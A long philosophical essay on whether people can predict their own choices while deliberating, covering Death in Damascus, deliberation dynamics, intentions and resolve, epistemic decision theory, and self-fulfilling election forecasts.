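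Joyce still says only that the diner *need not* match her beliefs about her order to her past record. Liu and Price think this is too weak. They say she *can't*, because someone who is deliberating has stopped weighing evidence about herself altogether. That is a stronger claim about what people are able to do, and transparency doesn't obviously support it. You normally find out whether you believe it is raining by looking out of the window, but you could also notice that you have picked up an umbrella. In the same way, the diner could notice that she keeps returning to the reds.

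It may also matter whether her credence is useful for anything else. Suppose the waiter needs to know now whether to open a bottle of red to let it breathe, and she hasn't decided what to drink. If she tells him to open it because she will probably want it, her 95% credence guides what she does, as credences normally do. Levi might say that she should decide about the bottle and the wine together. If she can't do that yet, she will choose the wine after she answers the waiter, and Levi doesn't object to credences about later choices.

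The minister is in this position for most of her months of deliberation. She may have to decide in March whether to pay for training more installers, but she won't decide on the top-up until June. In March, the top-up is still a future choice, so even on Levi's view she can estimate how likely she is to choose it. The thesis rules out forecasting only the decision she is making at the time.

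## Choosing a city when Death has predicted you: do credences about acts have work to do?

A diner's credence that she will order red may help her tell the waiter when to open a bottle. Spohn argues that it can't help her choose the wine, because for that she needs to know only what each wine would lead to and how much she would like the result. Nobody could infer the credence from her choices or preferences, so Spohn concludes that a decision model should leave it out.

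The insulation programme seems to support this. A minister who knows that installers are plentiful compares the chance of success with a top-up (80%) and without one (70%), and asks whether the difference is worth the money. A credence that she will choose the top-up adds nothing to the comparison.

Even if Spohn is right about this, she may still have the credence. Hájek, borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Edward Elliott, notes that how much someone wants sunshine is irrelevant to a choice that can't affect the weather, but it would be strange to infer that nobody has wishes about the weather. Whether Spohn is right depends on how people should weigh their options, and there are two main theories about that.

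### Evidence and causes

Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, uses conditional forecasts, weighting each outcome by its probability given that the person performs the act. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum, over possible states of the world *S*, of P(*S* | *A*) times the value of doing *A* in *S*.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would bring about. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, uses watches to illustrate the difference between evidence and causation. Learning that you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. When an act *A* can't affect whether the world is in state *S*, a causal decision theorist replaces P(*S* | *A*) with her unconditional credence P(*S*).

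The theories conflict on Newcomb's problem, the puzzle behind the two-box experiment described earlier. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) uses a version in which box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a 90% reliable predictor expected Mary to take only box A, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Under evidential decision theory, taking only box A is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2, so Mary should take only box A.

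A causal decision theorist points out that Mary can't change what is already in the boxes. If her credence that she will take only box A is *q*, she should think there is a 0.1 + 0.8*q* chance that it holds $10. Box A alone is then worth 1 + 8*q*, and both boxes are worth 2 + 8*q*. Her credence changes both figures, but taking both boxes is always worth a dollar more. Spohn could accept this, because *q* never affects which option is better.

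### Death's appointment book

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a harder case in 1978. A traveller in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo learns that Death plans to take her soul. Weeks ago, he predicted which city she would choose and wrote it in his appointment book, and he will wait for her there. Suppose that his prediction is right 90% of the time whichever city she picks, and that she assigns a utility of 1 to surviving and 0 to dying.

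On the evidential theory each city is worth 0.1, so she has no reason to prefer either. A causal decision theorist needs her credence about where Death is. If her credence that she will go to Aleppo is *c*, her credence that Death is there is 0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*) = 0.1 + 0.8*c*. She survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, so

value of Damascus = 0.1 + 0.8*c*

value of Aleppo = 0.9 − 0.8*c*.

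If she is 80% confident that she will go to Aleppo, Damascus is worth 0.74 and Aleppo only 0.26, so she turns towards Damascus. But once she is 80% confident that she will go to Damascus, the two figures swap and Aleppo looks better. She has a reason to change her mind unless *c* = 0.5, when each city is worth 0.5.

Here the ranking of the cities depends on your credence about which one you will choose. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use the term decision dependence for cases where what you ought to do, given your beliefs, depends on what you believe you will do. According to Hájek, they also argue that some problems get the right answer only if the person thinks they are unlikely to take an obviously bad option.

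This could happen if the traveller had a third option, staying in the desert, where she would certainly die of thirst. If Death predicts that she will stay, he waits in Damascus. Suppose he is again 90% reliable, and her credences are 0.6 in staying, 0.3 in Aleppo and 0.1 in Damascus. The chance that Death is in Damascus is then 0.66, so Aleppo looks better. But she has no reason to stay in the desert. If she rules that out and scales up her other two credences in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25, the chance that Death is in Damascus falls to 0.30, and Damascus looks better. A defender of the crowding-out thesis could get the same result by leaving the desert out of the traveller's options, but would still have to say how she compares the two cities.

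### Deliberating in small steps

If the traveller became certain that she would go to whichever city looked better at the moment, she would switch back and forth forever. In 1990 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that she instead changes her credences gradually as she deliberates. She works out the value of each city and averages the two values, weighting each by how likely she thinks she is to go there. Skyrms calls this average the value of her "status quo". She raises her credence that she will go to a city if it is worth more than the status quo and lowers it if the city is worth less. Then she updates her credence about where Death is and starts again.

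Under one of Skyrms's rules, which Joyce sets out, an agent's new credence in an act is her old credence times the act's value, divided by the value of the status quo. Starting from 0.8, her credence in Aleppo becomes 0.8 × 0.26 / 0.356 = 0.584. The next updates bring it close to one half.

| Step | Credence in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Value of status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
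| Start | 0.800 | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.567 | 0.489 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.500 |

Joyce gives a reason why the agent should not act on the first row. Her credences at any moment determine how she should evaluate the cities, but she should act on that evaluation only when it reflects all her evidence about what her acts would cause. Finding that Damascus looks better is evidence that she will go there, and therefore that Death is there. When her credence that she will go to Damascus is one half, the evaluation gives her no further evidence to take into account.

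Arntzenius uses the same steps but thinks an ideally rational person would already be at the stable point. On his view, which he admits is odd, her decision is the state of being 50% confident in each city, and decision theory assesses that state of mind rather than the journey she then makes. This differs from deciding to let a coin choose, since people rarely have a randomising device in their heads, and using one would be a further option in a different problem. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases the proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities.

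The stable credence can differ from one half. Joyce works through an example from Andy Egan in which an assassin deciding whether to shoot a king may have a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. Killing the king is worth 10, missing −10 and holding fire 0, so shooting and holding fire are equally good when the chance of a lesion is 50%. The assassin initially thinks she has a 75% chance of having the lesion if she shoots and a 12.5% chance if she doesn't. If she keeps those figures fixed, her credence that she will shoot is stable at 60%.

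The assassin could instead hold fixed the rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot, which are 70% and 10%. Her stable credence is then 40%. Joyce leans towards this second method, which treats the lesion as a partial cause of her choice, but says he has no principled argument against the first. So requiring a stable act credence isn't enough, because the assassin also has to decide what her choice is evidence of.

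Halfway to Aleppo, the traveller is almost sure she will arrive, and Damascus now looks much better, at nearly 0.9 against 0.1. Arntzenius thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision, which is partly why he counts the state of mind as the decision. Joyce (2012) replies in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that she can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret, as long as it maximises causal expected utility on all the available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Joyce's answer seems more useful to the traveller, since she has to go to one of the cities.

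### Doing without act credences

Evidential decision theory can probably manage without act credences. The usual ratio formula defines P(*S* | *A*) as P(*S* and *A*) / P(*A*), which requires a probability for the act. But Hájek, though he defends act credences, would rather treat conditional probabilities as basic. Liu and Price quote a similar idea from Ramsey, that someone can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* "without a definite degree of belief in *p*". On this view, the traveller can be 90% confident that Death will be in Aleppo if she goes there, without any credence about whether she will go.

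This doesn't help the causal decision theorist, who needs the unconditional probability that Death is in Aleppo. The two conditional probabilities show only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Any exact value would commit the traveller to a credence about where she will go, just as the 77% forecast committed the minister to one about the top-up. Hájek concludes that causal decision theory needs act credences in cases like this. Levi agreed that the theory requires people to predict their own acts, but he counted this against the theory because he thought they couldn't do so while deliberating.

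Joyce denies that the theory requires it. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, he argues that both theories use only the probability of each state on the supposition that the person performs the act. The calculation doesn't use the probability that she performs it, so act probabilities "wash out".

The formula 0.9 − 0.8*c* for Aleppo is consistent with his view, even though it contains *c*, the traveller's credence that she will go there. The formula includes *c* only because it is evidence about where Death is. If a reliable friend told her that Death was in Damascus, she would go to Aleppo and *c* would no longer matter. So the theory doesn't require her to predict her choice first. She needs a credence about where Death is, and if her own choice is her best clue, that credence implies one about her choice.

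The minister could be in a similar position. Suppose installation firms have already chosen whether to hire staff based on what they expected her to decide, and she has no hiring figures. Her own inclinations are then evidence about how many installers there are, and so about how much a top-up would achieve. Once she gets the figures, Spohn is right again and she can ignore what she expects to do.

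Schwarz (2020) asks in *Objects of Choice* what such a credence would be about. In models like Skyrms's, deciding on an option means becoming certain of it. But a traveller who decides on Aleppo shouldn't be certain she will get there, because a sandstorm might stop her. Describing her option as only *trying* to go doesn't solve the problem, since people can be unsure what they have decided. Ordinary descriptions of options can also be too coarse. A marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle and couldn't describe most of them.

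Schwarz therefore suggests that decision models should use "virtual" propositions as options, which don't describe acts in ordinary terms. If that is right, a credence that she will arrive in Aleppo combines uncertainty about whether she will choose it with uncertainty about whether she will get there if she does. The crowding-out thesis concerns only the uncertainty about her choice.

### Ten dollars in Hoboken, fifteen in Secaucus

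Small steps can lead to a worse result than a large one. In an example from Fusco, a man can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected him to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected him to go. He starts 75% confident that he will stay. If we treat the predictor as infallible, staying is worth 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. Under Skyrms's rules, he grows more confident of staying until he is certain, and he collects $10.

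Arntzenius would have him choose Secaucus, because he thinks an ideally rational person is in the stable state with the highest value. Fusco would allow either choice, because she requires only ratifiability, meaning that once he is sure he will take an option, no alternative looks better. Both cities meet that condition here, whereas neither Damascus nor Aleppo does.

Credences about acts matter less in Fusco's version than in Skyrms's, because in Fusco's the man's initial credence of 75% makes no difference. Someone with no credence about his choice could still ask what he would believe if he were sure of staying, or sure of going.

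But Fusco does rely on changing act credences to answer an objection from the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga argues that a causal decision theorist can't both bet sensibly on a deterministic theory of physics and take both boxes in a Newcomb problem based on that theory. His proof assumes that both calculations use the same credences. Fusco replies that the prizes can change what people expect to do, and therefore what they think someone predicted. Suppose a second predictor has put $20 in the Hoboken man's bank account if she expected him to stay, and has left $5 in Secaucus whatever she expected. If this is the only offer, going is always worth $5 more than staying. So although he starts from the same 75% in both problems, he ends up confident that he'll stay in the first and go in the second.

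Another objection concerns safe options. Suppose a monastery offers to hide the traveller from Death if she lives in silence for the rest of her life, and she values that life at 0.4. Death waits in one city or the other whatever he predicted, so the causal values of the two cities add up to 1, and at least one is worth 0.5 or more. A causal decision theorist will therefore decline the offer, even though only one in ten of the travellers who choose a city survive. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argue that cases with a safe option are especially difficult for the theory. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replies that the theory favours the gamble only for someone who is neutral about risk. A causal decision theorist can build in some caution, or can reject the intuition that favours safety on the grounds that such caution is irrational.

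Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, has since found a problem for the form of causal decision theory that relies on claims such as "if I went to Aleppo, Death would be there". A causal decision theorist would want an undecided traveller to give this claim a probability of 50%, although the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she goes there is 90%. Fusco argues, from assumptions that classical causal theorists and their critics share, that the two probabilities can't differ once we account for how she would update on learning what she did. This form of causal decision theory would then no longer differ from evidential decision theory. The calculations for Damascus and Aleppo used credences about where Death is rather than such claims, so the result doesn't directly undermine them.

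### Showing someone the prediction

The traveller never sees Death's appointment book. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers what happens when people do see predictions about their own actions. A machine predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob, a rebellious test subject, does the opposite of whatever he is told. He does something if the machine gives it less than a 50% chance, and otherwise doesn't.

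Three assumptions conflict: that the machine can accurately predict any process, that Bob always defies a prediction he receives, and that Bob can receive the machine's prediction about him. The argument resembles the proof that no computer program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It isn't very plausible that Bob is unable to rebel, or that the machine would break down whenever researchers tried the experiment. That leaves the earlier claim that even full information isn't always enough to predict a free agent.

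This limit applies only to predictions that Bob sees. A researcher who knows his rule can't show him an accurate prediction, but she can show him "80%" and correctly write in a sealed note that he won't do it. The limit also depends on how Bob reacts to predictions. If he ignored them, he would be as predictable as anyone else, and if he liked to confirm them, they would come true.

The abrupt change at 50% also matters, as it did in the Covid-19 example. If Bob reacted gradually, some number would be accurate, but his choice would be partly random. Arntzenius thinks no physical predictor could react to someone's credences with a perfect jump, because the laws of physics are plausibly continuous. If the same is true of Bob, he might waver at numbers very close to 50%, but the machine still couldn't show him a correct, confident prediction.

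Bob enjoys defying predictions, so learning what the machine expects gives him a real reason to do something else. That reasoning isn't bad in the way that "I'll probably order red, so I should" is. Predicting himself might be different, because if he can't help knowing what he is about to do once he has formed an intention, he has no chance to rebel against that knowledge.

The traveller has an even better reason than Bob to defy a prediction. If she could read Death's appointment book, she would go to the city not listed for her, and Death's prediction would be wrong no matter how much he knew.

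## Entering a marathon and leaping a chasm: predicting success that depends on you

The diner can order whichever wine she chooses, and the traveller will probably reach whichever city she sets out for. Other decisions are much harder to carry out. People who decide to get fit or finish writing a book often fail, even when nobody stops them.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe a runner considering entering a marathon. She has an 80% chance of getting a place through a lottery. If she gets one and nothing outside her control stops her, there is also an 80% chance that she will run. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. Leaving aside injuries and other accidents, he would put her overall chance of running at 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

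Marušić and Schwenkler think the runner should treat the two 80% figures differently. She doesn't control the lottery, so her decision to run has to be conditional on getting a place. But it can't also be conditional on her ending up running, because then it wouldn't settle whether she runs.

Her decision can also allow for an injured ankle, which would give her a reason not to run. It can't allow for wanting to stay in bed on race day, because they think merely wanting to skip the race gives her no reason to skip it. If it does, she has only decided to start training and see how she feels.

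They think she should treat the 20% chance that she will drop out as evidence that running a marathon is hard, and consider whether it is worth the effort and what would make it easier. She could train alone, pay to join a training group, or pay much more for the group and a personal trainer. But they think she shouldn't use the evidence to predict whether she will run.

She probably can't choose between the training plans without predicting anything. The trainer is worth hiring only if he makes her more likely to run, or makes the training less unpleasant, by enough to justify his fee. If she cares mostly about finishing, she needs at least a rough idea of her chances under each plan.

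### What to believe and what to tell the organiser

Marušić and Schwenkler's main objection to such predictions is that they don't fit with her decision. Having decided to run and looked at the odds, she would say "I will run, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", which they consider incoherent.

They remove the conflict by giving her belief a different basis. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that an intention is simply a belief that you will do something, held because you think it worth doing. For example, a student's belief that she will fail an exam is a prediction if she holds it because she hasn't studied, and an intention if she holds it because failing would impress someone she likes.

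This would explain why people usually express an intention by saying what they will do, and why they plan around their intentions. Someone who intends to be in Paris in February arranges to meet friends there, which would be odd if she thought it was an open question whether she would go.

Marušić and Schwenkler accept that beliefs should follow the evidence when the facts don't depend on your reasoning, as when you work out whether a politician will enter a race. But they argue that whether you will enter a race yourself depends on what you conclude, so there is no answer for you to discover beforehand.

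On this view, a runner who has fully made up her mind should believe that she will run if she gets a place, and tell people so, though she may not know that she will. Marušić and Schwenkler compare her to someone who does a long calculation correctly but has good evidence that he often makes mistakes. That evidence prevents him from knowing the answer, just as a 20% chance of dropping out prevents the runner from knowing that she will run.

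Suppose 1,000 such runners get places and all tell the organiser they will run. If no accidents stop them, about 800 will turn up, so an organiser who believes them all will order about 200 medals too many. Marušić and Schwenkler could say the organiser should use the 80% figure because she isn't the one deciding. But a runner who wants to help her could say, "I've decided to run, and about one in five people like me drop out." The insulation minister could answer the Treasury the same way if it asked whether she would spend the money she had promised.

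People also seem able to intend things they doubt they will do. Michael Bratman gives the example of intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home while suspecting that, once on his bike, he will ride straight past. Marušić and Schwenkler call this a partial intention, and say an intention can be partial because someone is unsure of succeeding as well as because she hasn't quite made up her mind. This fits the bookshop case but creates a problem in the marathon case. If the runner is unsure because of the 20%, she too has only a partial intention. To intend outright, she has to be surer than her record warrants. Hauthaler (2023), in *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, also argues that the theory fails to account for various aspects of intentions and how people express them.

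### Vavova's puzzle

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova says that ordering wine is too easy to show why anyone would worry about predicting their own choices. She instead considers a would-be runner who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If the runner believes she will keep the next one, she goes against her evidence. If she accepts that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

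It therefore seems that people in her position must be irrational or insincere, or else never resolve to do anything difficult, which would rule out most wedding vows. Hájek argues that people can have credences about their options while deliberating. Vavova objects that he doesn't address this puzzle.

She thinks it matters for her own students. By one estimate, women hold only 16.6% of full-time jobs in philosophy. A teacher who thinks only about the odds seems forced to tell a woman starting out to give up, lie to her about her chances, or encourage her to ignore them.

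To show that deliberation makes a difference, Vavova compares the runner with a very disciplined athlete who has a 30% chance of getting a marathon place by lottery. Both have a 30% chance of running, and a bookmaker should offer the same odds on each. But the runner can decide not to give up, whereas the athlete can't decide to win the lottery. If the runner treats her 30% as if it came from a lottery, she misjudges what she controls, and that mistake may cause her to fail.

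The version of the crowding-out thesis that Vavova finds most plausible therefore says that people can, but *shouldn't*, look at their own choices as a stranger would while making them. She takes this from Marušić's earlier work. She sketches a weaker view of her own, which she sums up as "deliberation complicates prediction". On this view, a person who is deliberating can rationally have credences about whether she will succeed, but they play a different role than they would for an onlooker. For example, a smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail should use that knowledge to arrange support before she tries.

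This avoids the gaps in credence that Hájek objected to, but Vavova has to say what the different role is. One of her suggestions is that the runner's confidence in success may exceed the objective chance, because statistics don't constrain free choices the way they constrain lotteries. Another is that the runner's record is weaker evidence than the lottery odds, so the runner should be less sure that 30% is the right figure. Vavova presents both only as sketches.

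Over several resolutions, following the first suggestion would make the runner's forecasts less accurate. Suppose she makes ten resolutions, gives each a 50% chance, and keeps three, her usual rate. Her average Brier score will be 0.25, when she could have scored 0.21 by sticking to 30%. If deciding freely made her more likely to succeed, her record should already reflect that, since she made her past resolutions freely too. The second suggestion is more plausible when her record is short or her circumstances have changed.

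Morton and Sarah Paul (2018), in a paper on grit, take a middle position. They argue that people who persevere are often slow to give up despite real evidence that they will fail, and that this can be rational. But they think it might be irrational for people facing severe scarcity or oppression. This is a problem for Vavova's students, because the people with the most discouraging statistics may also be the ones for whom discounting them is riskiest.

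### Whether you will and whether to

In *Prediction And Decision*, a talk to the Aristotelian Society in London, Hieronymi (2026) rejects the idea that people predict and decide from separate standpoints. She traces it to Kant, who wanted to make room for free will alongside science. In the talk's handout, *Decision and Prediction*, Hieronymi (2026) explains that the real difference is between two questions.

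A tennis player can ask *whether she will* lose a match. She answers by considering evidence, such as how good her opponent is, and anyone else could ask the same question about her. She can also ask *whether to* lose it, which she answers by considering what would make losing worthwhile. That answer is an intention. Either way, she ends up with the view that she will lose.

Marušić and Schwenkler think that prediction and decision both answer the question of what a person will do, but on different grounds. Hieronymi thinks they answer two different questions. If Hieronymi is right, a person can answer one before the other.

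Believing that you will do something is different from deciding to do it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but your belief doesn't make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, they still have to make you decide to.

A prediction can still be a reason for a decision. The tennis player might throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength. Hieronymi also describes "happy cases", in which people are certain they will do what they think they should. Someone might decide to become a whistleblower partly because she is certain her resolve will hold.

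This challenges even the weak version of the crowding-out thesis, which says only that a person who is choosing isn't certain what she will do. A defender could reply that the person is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. Your best friend tells you that you will adopt a child, and you believe her before you have worked through the reasons. As you begin to see them, you don't have to forget what she said, and if anything, you become more convinced that she knows you well.

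A friend's word probably justifies high confidence more often than it justifies certainty. But even 95% confidence while you are still deciding contradicts the strong thesis, which allows no credence at all. The case also suggests that Liu and Price exaggerate when they say that deliberating people have stopped weighing evidence about themselves.

Hieronymi accepts that deliberating about something your efforts can't affect, such as whether you will ever die, is usually unreasonable. But an outcome can be certain and still depend on your efforts. You may be certain to adopt the child because you are certain that you will decide to, and then it would be a mistake to sit back and wait for it to happen.

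Cases are harder when people predict that they will do something they think they shouldn't. A standard example is Professor Procrastinate. It would be best for him to agree to review a book and then write the review, but he knows he would put it off. He might find a way to make himself write it, perhaps by raising the stakes. If he can't, Hieronymi thinks he should decline, because simply resolving to do better would be irresponsible. In this case, his record has to count as evidence of what he will do, as well as of how hard the job will be.

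Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, thinks flawed people should anticipate their failings and try to limit the damage, but must not take advantage of them. A runner who expects to give up in the third month can reasonably decide not to pay for a year at the gym. But if she just wants to sleep in today, she can't use the same expectation as an excuse to skip training.

### Confidence that changes the odds

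The runner's decision affects whether she runs because she acts on it. Hilary Greaves, in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), considers people whose credences affect the outcome more directly. She asks what they should believe if their only aim is accuracy.

In Leap, a man stands at the edge of a chasm. Confidence helps him so much that if he jumps with credence *x* that he will get across, his chance of success is *x*. The reaction function, applied here to a private credence instead of a published forecast, is *f*(*x*) = *x*, so every credence is self-consistent.

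In Promotion, an employee's insecure boss prefers people who doubt themselves, and she can't fake self-doubt. If her credence that she will get the promotion is *x*, her chance of getting it is 1 − *x*, so only a credence of 0.5 is self-consistent.

The Brier score is one measure of the accuracy of their credences, and lower scores are better. The leaper's expected score is *x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*², which simplifies to *x*(1 − *x*). The employee's is (1 − *x*)³ + *x*³.

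| Credence | Leap: chance | Leap: expected score | Promotion: chance | Promotion: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A leaper who is 50% confident is exactly right about his chances, but he has the worst expected score in the column. He would score better if he became certain, because that would make the outcome certain too. A rain forecaster can't improve her score this way, since she can't make the weather less uncertain.

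The leaper is just as accurate if he is sure he will fall as if he is sure he will get across, so accuracy gives him no reason to prefer either belief. He has an excellent reason to prefer the second because he wants to live.

In Promotion, the self-consistent credence of 0.5 has the best expected accuracy. That seems right, but it depends on the numbers. Suppose her chance were 0.9 − 0.5*x* instead. The self-consistent credence would be 0.6, with an expected score of 0.240. A credence of 0.575 would score very slightly better, at 0.239, even though her chance would then be about 0.61. She would therefore maximize her expected accuracy by adopting a credence that she could see was too low. An AI that reports probabilities can face the same incentive if its reports change the odds.

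### The child on the grass

In Greaves's most troubling case, a woman walking in a garden can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of them has a 50% chance of coming out to play. If she is certain that there isn't, they will all come out. In between, each child's chance of coming out falls steadily from 100% to 50% as she becomes more confident that there is a child in front of her.

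The sensible response is to be certain about the child she can see and 50% confident about each of the others. Her expected Brier scores then add up to 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out, she scores 1 for her one mistake and 0 for everything else. This total of 1 is much better than 2.5, so she would have to deny what she can see to maximise accuracy.

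Greaves tries several theories, including versions of evidential and causal decision theory in which the options are credences. One version of the causal theory gives sensible answers in most of her cases, but none of the theories gives the intuitive answer in the garden case. She concludes that rational belief, as people ordinarily understand it, probably doesn't mean choosing the beliefs that lead to the most accuracy. Someone committed to accuracy could still accept the strange verdict, since the woman would be right about more things.

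The strongest objection to that reply is that the ten children have nothing to do with whether there is a child in front of the woman. They give her a reason to *want* to believe that there isn't one, as a bribe would. Hieronymi distinguishes the question of whether a belief would be good to have from the question the belief answers. The gain in accuracy is relevant to the first, but the woman's belief answers the question of whether the child is there, and only evidence is relevant to that.

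Choosing a belief for its effects can go wrong even when the only effect that counts is the accuracy of that same belief. Judging each belief only by its own accuracy gives the right answer in the garden, because she can no longer make up for one false belief with ten true ones. But it doesn't help the employee who would score best with a credence of 0.575, because that case involves only one belief.

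Marušić and Schwenkler also reject choosing beliefs for their benefits, although they let the runner believe more than her record supports. Their runner's reason for believing that she will run is that she thinks running is worthwhile, not that the belief would be useful, and she will make the belief true by running. They explicitly exclude beliefs that come true just because someone holds them, so their theory doesn't entitle the leaper to be certain.

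The objection is weaker in Leap than in the garden, because a leaper who becomes certain of success contradicts none of his evidence. If he knows how confidence affects him, his certainty also gives him good grounds for being certain. The difficulty is becoming certain, since at the edge he has equally good grounds for every credence from 0 to 1. A coach he trusted could make him certain by telling him he was sure to get across, and she would be right. She would also have been right if she had told him he was sure to fall.

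## Election polls and AI predictions: when people hear what is forecast of them

The coach at the edge of the chasm speaks to one person, but a published forecast may reach millions, who react both to the forecast and to what they expect one another to do.

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes a fictional bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank really can't pay. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He contrasts the rumour with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit. He also warns that a false prophet can cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start.

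A prediction that a bank will fail may come true because the bank was already insolvent, and not because anyone believed the prediction. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore calls a belief self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different result. Biggs also requires that some of the people involved misunderstand what happened. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know that this is the reason, so the convention doesn't count. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that change beliefs at random. For example, researchers pick a few pupils at random, persuade the teacher that they have special potential, and compare their results with their classmates' at the end of the year.

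Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote, but Morgenstern had worried about it twenty years earlier. One of his examples is Sherlock Holmes's escape from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. A public forecaster seems to have the same problem. If she adjusts her forecast to allow for people's reactions, they will react to the adjusted forecast, and she will have to adjust it again.

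### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954, two papers addressed this problem by looking for a forecast that would still be right after people had reacted to it. Simon wrote about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about prices.

Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some voters sympathise with whoever is behind, so if a pollster announces that she will get a share *p*, she actually gets *f*(*p*) = 0.70 − 0.2*p*. (This reaction function gives a share of the vote instead of a probability, but it works the same way.) Announcing 50% doesn't change her result, because then neither candidate is behind. If the pollster announces 60%, she gets 58%, and if the pollster announces 58%, she gets 58.4%. The self-consistent forecast, which comes true when it is announced, is the solution of *p*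 = 0.70 − 0.2*p*, which is 0.70 / 1.2, or about 58.3%.

A graph shows why such a number must exist. The announced share is along the bottom and the resulting share is up the side, both from 0% to 100%, so the two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function is a curve from the left edge of the graph to the right edge. It can't start below the diagonal, because no share is less than 0%, and it can't end above the diagonal, because no share is more than 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point will come true. In the candidate's case, the curve is a straight line that starts at 70%, ends at 50% and crosses the diagonal at 58.3%.

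For a forecast of one quantity, this result follows from the intermediate value theorem in calculus, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends it to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

The theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but the pollster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the pollster would need to know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe her. If the poll persuades only half as many voters, the function becomes 0.65 − 0.1*p* and the self-consistent forecast is 59.1%. Announcing 58.3% would then be wrong by slightly less than one percentage point.

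The pollster also has to make clear whether she is publishing a poll result or a forecast. If 60% of the people she interviewed supported the candidate, reporting 58.3% as the poll result would be false, even though it is a correct forecast of the election. She could publish the poll result with a forecast beside it. If voters react only to the poll result, the correct forecast is 58%.

### Complacent supporters and bandwagons

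Reaction functions can also jump. Suppose the candidate's supporters turn out in force unless they hear that she is above 55%, in which case many of them stay at home. She gets 60% of the vote if the announced share is 55% or less, and 52% if it is higher. No announcement comes true, because every figure up to 55% leads to 60% and every higher figure leads to 52%. (Even with jumps like this, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated.)

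More realistically, different supporters would become complacent at slightly different announced shares. If the candidate's actual share falls steadily from 60% to 52% as the announced share rises from 54% to 56%, an announcement of 55.2% comes true. But the pollster couldn't find this number by repeatedly correcting her forecast. If she started at 60%, she would correct it to 52%, then back to 60%, and continue alternating indefinitely.

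The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem was about corrections like these, and argued that correct public prediction is possible if the corrections converge. In the underdog example they converge, from 60% to 58%, 58.4%, 58.32% and so on. But Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood them. Their theorem is about whether a correct prediction exists, and one can exist even if the corrections never converge.

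In a 1998 letter to a newspaper, John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to choices, because they are discrete. Each voter does switch abruptly from one candidate to another, but in a large electorate people switch at different points, so the total can change almost smoothly and a forecast can be right to within a few votes. The objection is stronger for a single person such as Bob, the rebellious test subject, who either does something or doesn't.

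Even without abrupt choices, uncertainty can prevent a public prediction from being statistically correct. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in otherwise well-behaved models of an economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

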